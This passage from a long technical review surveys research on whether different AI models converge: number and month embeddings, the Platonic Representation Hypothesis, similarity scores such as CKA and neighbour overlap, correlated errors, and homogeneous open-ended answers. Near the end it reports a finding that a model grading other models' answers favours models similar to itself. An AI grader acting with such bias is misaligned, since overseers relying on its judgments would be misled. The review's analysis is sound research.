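Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of these models, in released models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings, which are not language models. The same spikes appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

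The probe results varied much more. In a transformer, κ was 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10. In Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, it was 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance, although its Fourier signal at period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. As in the second row of the table, the periodic signal in its embeddings is much smaller than the variation among numbers that share a remainder. Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes *spectral convergence* and the readable remainders *geometric convergence*.

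Other studies of released models mostly agree about the waves. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the same 63 dominant frequencies in eight models from three families. They chose 63 because it was the largest cut-off that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure means little. They also left out models above 30 billion weights, which excluded OLMo 2 32B, a known exception. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, had found little sign of the wave pattern in that model, yet it got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, so the common pattern is not the only one that works.

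### Removing one signal at a time

For the main experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and its optimiser, Muon, fixed and altered what the model could learn from the text in four ways:

- They blocked attention between stretches of text so that at most $k$ numbers were visible together. With $k=1$, the model saw the words around a number but never a second number.
- They cut the text into short windows. With a window of two tokens, the model could use only the token immediately before the one it had to predict.
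- They swapped the numbers in each passage for a run of numbers from other documents. The numbers kept realistic neighbours among themselves but lost their connection to the words.
- They replaced every number with a random draw from the overall frequencies, which left only how common each number is.

| Training condition | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 / 2 / 1 numbers visible together | 77.2 / 53.0 / 45.0 |
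| Windows of 64 / 8 / 4 / 2 tokens | 72.0 / 51.7 / 47.4 / 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 0 |

The spikes remained after every alteration, including the last. The random draws preserve only how often each number appears, so that alone is enough to produce the spikes. Two models with matching spectra may therefore have learned nothing in common about numbers except which ones people write most often.

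The readable remainders depend on context, and no single kind of context accounts for them. With words alone, κ is 45, and allowing more numbers to appear together raises it most of the way back to its original value. The sequence of numbers alone seems to give 28.8, but this may be an underestimate because swapping also puts numbers next to misleading words. The short windows have a similar problem because they make the model worse at predicting all text.

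The scores also depend on what a *linear* probe can extract from the embeddings. On unaltered text, κ was 63.5 at period 5 and 85.4 at period 10. But a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, so the period-10 probe could have achieved a κ of at least 83 at period 5. The information was in the embeddings, but a probe for period 5 has to group numbers ending in 2 with those ending in 7, which may not be possible with a flat boundary.

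The results are strong evidence for one part of the data account, because the shared structure weakened or vanished when only the training signal changed. *Rewriting History* (2025) used a similar design for facts, adding or removing relevant documents before training. Adding documents consistently helped models learn a fact, and removing them consistently hindered learning, though models sometimes still learned the fact. As with numbers, the text seems to contain several overlapping sources of the same information.

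### The same text with a different recipe

The data account is incomplete, because the LSTM extracted the same structure from the same text only after a modest change in architecture. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, raised κ from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10.

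The optimiser had a smaller effect. At period 10, the transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW, and Gated DeltaNet scored 77.8 and 69.7. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, scored higher with AdamW (80.1) than with Muon (76.7). All three learned readable remainders with either optimiser, so on natural text the optimiser affected only how clear the structure was.

In models trained only on addition, the tokeniser had the largest effect. Fu and colleagues first used sums of numbers with up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into chunks of three. In 1,700 + 2,600, the last chunks are 700 and 600, which add up to 1,300, so the model must output 300 and carry the 1. Each output chunk is therefore the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000. The model uses the same embeddings to read and write numbers, so the need to produce these remainders shapes the embeddings directly.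 Remainders at periods 2, 5 and 10 are useful because all three numbers divide 1,000, and both optimisers reached nearly perfect κ at these periods.

They then used sums up to 999, where every number is a single token and nothing wraps around. When the task no longer favoured a particular structure, the models did not converge, and the outcome depended on the optimiser and the seed. Models trained with Muon had spikes at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. Those trained with AdamW eventually solved new sums with one seed but never did with another. The probes stayed near chance throughout.

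A further test with six-digit sums compared a tokeniser that split numbers into three-digit chunks with one that made most numbers single tokens, and only the model using chunks learned the remainders. But the comparison is confounded by token frequency, because a vocabulary with a token for each six-digit number has about a million number tokens, and each appears far less often in training.

Changing the number base changed the periods. In base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable, while base 16 produced spikes at arbitrary frequencies and no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), but 16 does not. I doubt this is the full explanation, because in any base, including 16, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each of the two numbers added is odd or even.

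These addition models are also relevant to the common-source account. They were trained without web text but learned the same periods as models trained on it, so shared documents cannot be necessary for the similarity. The models did share two human conventions, decimal notation and a tokeniser that works in thousands, and the base-15 result shows that the periods depend on the convention.

### Why months form a circle

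If structure in text shapes embeddings, a theory should be able to predict the shape from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, do this for months, years and places. They start from simple word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ appear together. The quantity

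$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

is positive for pairs that meet more often than chance. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that training approximately recovers the strongest patterns (eigenvectors) in this table.

Karkada and colleagues observe that $M$ for two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Four seasons are enough to see why this produces a circle. Suppose $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

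$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&-0.4&0.2\\0.2&1&0.2&-0.4\\-0.4&0.2&1&0.2\\0.2&-0.4&0.2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Apart from the pattern that treats all seasons alike, the strongest patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with strength 1.4. Using them as coordinates places the seasons in order around a circle, with winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has strength 0.2 and distorts the circle only slightly. For any such table, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves are strongest when association fades smoothly with distance, as it does for months. A range of years has a beginning and an end, so years form an open curve. US states form a distorted map.

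The predicted shapes match those found in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B, a language model. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years, which breaks the symmetry.

Karkada and colleagues also altered the data by erasing all the excess association between months from the table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. The months' associations with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are enough to reconstruct the calendar. Ten highly seasonal words were sufficient, but number words were not. This would explain why models trained on different samples of text find the same circle, since no particular sentences have to be in the sample. But the team edited a table for word embeddings and did not retrain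 a language model, so the evidence that this explanation applies to Gemma is only that the shapes match.

### What numbers and months leave open

Researchers chose numbers and months because they are unusually regular. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur near each other depends mostly on their musical relation, and the theory predicts the resulting chord embeddings almost exactly. The paper also reports a close match for ChordBERT, a neural network trained on chord sequences, but it derives that prediction from the network's own embeddings. The match therefore shows that the network has the symmetry, but not that the symmetry came from the data.

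Most concepts have no known symmetry of this kind, so nobody can predict what shape "justice" or "furniture" should have. Karkada and colleagues note that the geometry of hierarchical concepts remains unexplained. We cannot estimate from these cases how much of a whole model is shared. Even for numbers, the agreement between models is only partial. At period 7, κ is 84 in DeepSeek-V3 and at chance in Llama 3 8B, though it is nearly perfect in both at periods 2, 5 and 10.

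Networks that share a representation may also use different algorithms. Small networks trained on modular addition use circles to compute their answers. Llama 3.1 8B has a circle of months, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it doesn't move around this circle to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant internal activity from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they copied activity from the month question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month.

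## Comparing the internal representations of pretrained models

Most inputs lack the regular order of numbers and months, so researchers feed the same photographs or sentences to many released models and compare the models with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) concluded from such comparisons in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data, different objectives and even different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of one world, and models trained on either represent that world more accurately as they improve.

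### Evidence and proposed causes

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets, and ranked them by how well they adapted to other visual tasks. The models that adapted well represented a set of photographs in similar ways, while the weaker models differed more. The team then gave vision models images from Wikipedia and gave language models only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, also did better on commonsense and mathematics questions.

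Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Under the *multitask scaling hypothesis*, every extra task rules out some representations, so few remain for a model that must do many tasks well. This is Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle again, and it belongs to the data account. Under the *capacity hypothesis*, bigger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists, so different big models tend to converge on it. Under the *simplicity bias hypothesis*, networks are biased towards simple fits, and bigger networks more strongly so. They allow that this bias may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay or from the networks themselves, so the hypothesis is compatible with both the optimiser account and the volume account.

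Greater capacity alone could hardly make models converge, because a bigger model can also express a wider range of solutions. For models to converge, either the tasks must allow only one good solution, or there must be a bias toward one of the good solutions.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose that every event can appear as an image or as a text, with exactly one image and one text for each event. Consider a contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the inner product of its vectors for two observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

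$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. If snow and skis occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the first term is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, for the learner that sees pictures and also for the one that reads. Both therefore end with the same table of inner products. A similar table of word pairs gave Karkada and colleagues their circle of months. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues derived a map of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and it roughly matched the maps from language models and from human perception.

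Real captions break the one-to-one assumption. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and no photograph shows a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof covers only one-to-one observations. They also note that the similarity between their vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and leave open whether this is strong or weak alignment.

### Neighbour overlap and CKA

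That 0.16 is a neighbour overlap. Let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items that model $A$ places nearest to item $i$. For $n$ items, the overlap between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

It is 1 if the two models agree on every item's neighbours and 0 if they agree on none. Suppose an image model and a text model each place five items on a line, at these positions:

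| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Text model | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

With $k=2$, every item except the horse has the same two neighbours in both models. The horse's neighbours are the dog and the cat in the image model, and the car and the dog in the text model. The overlap is therefore $(2+2+1+2+2)/10 = 0.9$. With $k=1$, only the cat, the dog and the bus have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 0.6. The expected overlap between two unrelated models is $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for $k=2$ and 0.25 for $k=1$.

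CKA uses the similarities themselves. Subtract the average vector from each model's vectors, then list the inner products between all pairs of items in a table, with entries $G_{ij}$ for one model and $H_{ij}$ for the other. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}H_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2}}.$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and the denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1. For items on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.96 here. If the bus moves from 10 to 100 in the text model, every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at $k=1$ stays at 0.6, but CKA drops to 0.58. CKA depends on how far apart items are, and large distances count most.

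The choice of similarity score affected the original evidence from Huh and colleagues. They relied on neighbour overlap, and when they used CKA they saw only "a very weak trend of alignment between models" (quoted in Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*).

### Width, depth and chance agreement

Bigger models can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. One is width, the number of dimensions $d$ in a representation. Two sets of unrelated random vectors never have exactly zero correlation in a finite sample, and CKA adds up these small accidents over all pairs of dimensions. For independent Gaussian features of equal width, the score comes out near

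$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

Their image-text comparison used 1,024 items, and the ratio $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. The formula would give 0.16 for pure noise at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers these figures, but the chance level still rises with width. The chance level for neighbour overlap with $k=10$ is about 0.01 at any width.

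Depth also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare all pairs and report the highest score. Suppose each unrelated pair of layers had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding some threshold. The chance that at least one pair exceeded it would be 40 per cent with 10 independent pairs and more than 99 per cent with 100. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score highly by chance.

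Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer, and keep the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
4. Report how far $s$ lies above the threshold, as a share of the largest possible distance:

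$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60. Both get a corrected score of 0.25, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so the trend weakened but did not vanish. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are, and they call this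 narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt the explanation based on width. They treat each representation as a sum of directions that stand for attributes, such as "has fur". A wider model has room for these directions to be closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less and the similarity between two items better reflects the attributes they share. Across 30 models, the directions they extracted were closer to perpendicular in wider models, but the raw representations were not. Some of the gain from width could therefore be real. But the correction shuffles the models' own vectors, so it doesn't depend on treating representations as random noise. The objection applies more to the explanation of the chance level than to the measured level.

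### From a thousand images to millions

Among 1,024 varied images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have ten other vehicles as neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items. For the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

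Overlap stayed much higher between models with the same kind of input. Pairs such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP (a model trained on matched images and text), kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The small neighbourhoods were therefore not too noisy for two models to agree on. The image-text overlap was also stable when $k$ was kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size.

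A hypothetical example shows how both results could arise. Suppose an image model and a text model sort items into the same 100 equally sized categories, but order the items within each category independently. With 1,100 items, each category has 11 members, so at $k=10$ each item has the same ten neighbours in both models. With 1.1 million items, each category has 11,000 members, and the average overlap between the two sets of ten neighbours falls below 0.001. If $k$ grows to 10,999, the overlap returns to 1.

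The real models share more than this. Among 15 million items, an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues give about 800 times, which is the figure for a million items. They argue, reasonably, that this ratio is irrelevant, since identical representations would agree at every scale. Still, some agreement on fine detail seems to survive, though near-duplicate images account for part of it. They account for most of the surviving nearest-neighbour matches that the team inspected.

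The link between overlap and capability also depended on scale. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 more closely at $k=10$, but they did at $k=10{,}000$. Even with the original 1,024 items, the old trend did not extend to language models stronger than those Huh and colleagues had used when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. On those tests, a straight line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than a simple average would. The trend partly continued on the measures closest to predicting text. These checks used only the DINOv2 family, so higher overlap might be possible with better vision models.

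Captions may leave out too much of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the overlap between image and text models. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by CKA, image-text agreement then reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models. Measured by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the rank order of all pairwise distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. The RSA score was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. Models with the same kind of input agree on the weaker patterns, so those patterns are not noise.

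The high CKA level need not contradict the finding of Gröger and colleagues, which concerned how similarity changes with capability. Vision and language models could share a coarse layout at every size without sharing more of it as they grow.

### Replies about layers, distances and scale

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for depth can remove a real trend. The threshold for a maximum depends on the layer with the highest chance score, which may not be the layer with the highest real score. Suppose layer P of a language model scores 0.70 and has a threshold of 0.20 on its own, while layer Q scores 0.65 and has a threshold of 0.60. The real maximum comes from P, but Q raises the threshold for the maximum to at least 0.60. The corrected score is then at most 0.25, whereas P alone would get 0.625. If the chance level of a layer like Q rises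 as models grow, the correction could hide a real improvement in P.

In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. But LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so a trend within the family can swing widely. In a more useful test, they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway up or at the end, so that they couldn't pick a favourable one afterwards. The corrected CKA trend then kept its sign. This reopens the question of whether models converge in their overall geometry, but it doesn't establish that they do.

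*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once: neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA covers all pairs and uses their sizes. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces a global score that also ignores sizes. It joins all of a model's items into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share. In the five-item example, both trees connect cat, dog, horse, car and bus in that order, so their overlap is 1, although the models disagree about the nearest neighbours of two items. Across real vision and language models, tree overlap generally rose with capability even after correction for chance, as neighbour overlap did.

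Tree overlap mostly measures nearest neighbours again, so this is weaker evidence of global convergence than it seems. An item's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree, and Shi and colleagues calculate that such links make up about 88 per cent of the links that image and text models share. The remaining shared links are more common than chance would predict, but they show no established trend with size.

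You and colleagues also tested distances directly, by giving each shared link a weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are its lengths in the two models after scaling, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance for mismatch. As they lowered $\tau$, alignment weakened and the trend with capability flattened, for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that models converge on relations much more than on distances. Their settings make this conclusion less striking than it sounds. If two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, but only 0.00007 at $\tau=0.01$, the setting they call moderate. Hardly any two separately trained networks could pass such a test, so the flattening at low $\tau$ says little about whether distances agree approximately.

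Shi and colleagues reply that a fixed $k$ covers shorter distances as a collection grows, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from testing a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues describe their own experiment in much the same way, and the two papers differ mainly over what it implies. I think the comparison within one modality supports Koepke and colleagues on the main point. Those pairs of models were tested under the same change of scale and still agreed on a third or more of the neighbours, so an image model and a text model share much less fine structure than two image models do. This control is imperfect, however, because two OpenLLaMA models also share much of their training recipe.

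### Untrained networks

Shuffling shows how similar two models would look if their inputs were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity comes from training. Two networks given the same inputs may resemble each other even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using each model's activity at the last token of the prompt. Average CKA was 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between the trained versions. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them diverge, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

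The ranking of trained and untrained models may depend on which layers are averaged. Usama and Chang do not say which layers the 0.612 comes from, and elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models and 0.917 for deep ones, both higher than the untrained score. In another analysis, they split each model at the first layer where a probe can predict whether its answer will be correct. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 for deep layers.

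They also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. A simpler explanation may be that every prompt ended with the same token. Its embedding would then be identical for all 800 problems, and subtracting the average would leave only zeros.

Usama and Chang also report no scores corrected by shuffling, so the width of the representations could distort their comparisons. By the formula for Gaussian noise, two unrelated representations with 2,048 dimensions would reach a CKA of about 0.72 on 800 items. If training concentrates a model's activity in fewer directions, this chance level falls, so the raw score could fall even if the models came to share more.

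Width cannot easily explain the paper's other measurement, neighbour overlap, which was also higher in the untrained models (0.592 against 0.435). The paper gives $k$ as 5 in one place and 10 in another for what appear to be the same neighbour scores, but the chance level is below 0.02 either way. The 800 problems come from four tests with different formats, and if the models had in common only that they grouped problems by test, their overlap at $k=10$ would be about 0.05. The overlap between untrained networks must therefore reflect finer similarities between prompts, probably in the words they contain. With random weights, a transformer's attention spreads fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so two prompts with many words in common will produce similar activity in almost any such network.

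The result could also mean that training replaces a similarity based on shared words with a weaker one based on meaning, in which case a lower score could still reflect more shared learning. The untrained baseline does show that a high score between two language models is poor evidence of learned convergence unless it clearly exceeds the score for the same architectures with random weights. But we can't use the baseline to work out how much of the 0.612 score came from training, because the initial similarity may not have survived.

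This problem affects comparisons between images and captions less. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model share no input, so their representations should have little similarity. An image-text overlap of 0.135 may therefore be better evidence of learning than a CKA of 0.9 between two language models. The result for language models also may not hold for vision models. In Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision models, which included randomly initialised networks, the weak models varied more than the strong ones.

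### Shared data or shared training

Even when similarity between models clearly comes from learning, its cause remains uncertain. Larger released models have usually been trained on more data with more computing power, and often with newer methods, and any of these differences could make similarity rise with capability. The data account, the optimiser account and the common-source account could each explain such a rise. Ziyin and Chuang's proof supports the optimiser account for certain linear networks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge part of the common-source account, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

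Similarity between models' representations also doesn't show what the models have in common. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on an old problem in the philosophy of mind. An internal state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and correlation alone cannot show whether it stands for "dog" or for "dog or badly lit horse". Two models could share this state even if neither has captured a real-world category. Landau and Keren conclude that the alignment scores support a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

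In the original study, CLIP models, which learn from images together with text, matched language models better than other vision models did. The match weakened after further training on ImageNet classification. This links the similarity to what the models learned, but the further training changed both the data and the objective, so we can't separate their effects.

Shi and colleagues show that data and optimisation may affect different kinds of similarity. In a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, they proved that the training procedure determines whether the distances between representations match from run to run. In a small contrastive model, they proved that training two models with different objectives produces distances that have the same order but different values. Several of the predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet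 the theorems' assumptions, so we can't yet apply this distinction to released models.

Bangachev and colleagues came closest to holding the training recipe fixed, by comparing different words within the same pair of models. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, and the disagreement shrank roughly as the inverse square root of a word's frequency, much as sampling error does. All words in a model share its architecture and optimiser, so the pattern suggests that agreement depends on the amount of data. But a common word also produces more weight updates during training, so the amounts of data and optimisation still increase together.

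## Shared answers, errors and strategies in language models

Models with different internal representations can still give the same answers, and users see only the answers. Researchers can also compare answers from models whose weights are private. The comparison must account for the level of agreement expected by chance, because competent models often agree when both are right.

### Agreement that accuracy produces

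Raw agreement between models rises as they improve, even if their errors are independent. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of a set of four-option questions right, make their mistakes independently and choose wrong options at random. Both are right on 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent. When both are wrong, they pick the same option a third of the time, so they agree on 81.3 per cent of the questions overall. With 50 per cent accuracy, they would agree on only 33.3 per cent.

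Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models agree if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for independent models with the same accuracies. If the two models with 90 per cent accuracy are always certain of their answers and agree on 88 per cent of questions, their CAPA is 0.36. If two models with 50 per cent accuracy are just as certain and agree equally often, their CAPA is 0.82.

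Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on two collections of difficult questions. The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. Switching architectures did not seem to be enough to avoid the rise.

The score also depends on how certain the models are. Two identical models that give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1 on every question have a CAPA of 0, because $c_{\text{obs}}$ and $c_{\text{exp}}$ are both 0.52. If the models are instead fully certain, right on 70 per cent of questions and wrong in the same way on the rest, their CAPA is 1. Models that become more certain as they improve could therefore score higher without becoming more similar. Goel and colleagues found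 consistent trends with other measures, so certainty is unlikely to explain the trends fully.

### The same wrong answers

A simpler approach is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

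On the HuggingFace data, a shared developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6, as the common-source account predicts. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. Their regression could not control for shared training text or copied outputs, which developers rarely disclose. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

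Random choice is also a weak baseline, because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. If every model that errs picks the three wrong options with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two models with no common history will give the same wrong answer to 54 per cent of the questions they both miss, simply because of how the questions are written.

Mistakes in the answer key could even make models' agreement on errors rise with their accuracy. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 per cent of four-option questions, and two models make independent, random errors. If each knows the true answer to 60 per cent of the questions, they agree on 35 per cent of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each knows 95 per cent, they agree on 87 per cent, because most of their joint "errors" are then correct answers that the key rejects. If each knows 75 per cent, they agree on only 41 per cent,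 so a key of this quality would not by itself explain the HELM average.

Correlated errors cause practical problems, whatever their origin. Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy and found that a model grading other models' answers still favours models similar to itself. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers chose at random. This comparison exaggerates the problem, since 20 careful and independent recruiters would also turn down many of the same people.

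### Answers with no right option

Accuracy cannot explain why models agree on open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used a model that turns texts into vectors to measure how similar the answers were. Among the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to a request came from about eight of the 25 models. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

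Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question how to interpret these similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score in this range does not show that two answers express the same idea. Some of the effect remained under this stricter test, since 61 per cent of the pairs in one of the original experiments scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs.

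The count of eight models is equally hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if each model had a style entirely its own, and from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has worked out the equivalent count for 25 human writers.

Models clearly favour the river, which Schaeffer and colleagues found in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2 per cent of a set of the original answers. But they note that the comparison goes back to Heraclitus, so models may simply be reproducing a human habit. Neither paper has human answers to the same requests, so their data can't show whether this is the case. Wenger and Kenett (2025), quoted by Kim and colleagues, compared models with people on other creative tasks and found that the models resembled one another much more than people did.

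Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by model-written text as possible causes. The river metaphor would appear in almost any large sample of English, so shared data could explain it. Longer shared phrases are harder to explain that way. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different developers, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, though this could be an advertising cliché that both learned separately.

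Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that models whose usual answers agree can produce more varied ones. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery more than tripled one measure of variety across the pooled answers. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

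### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range

The same distinction matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yue and colleagues (2025) asked, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, whether this teaches models new ways to solve problems. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

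$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

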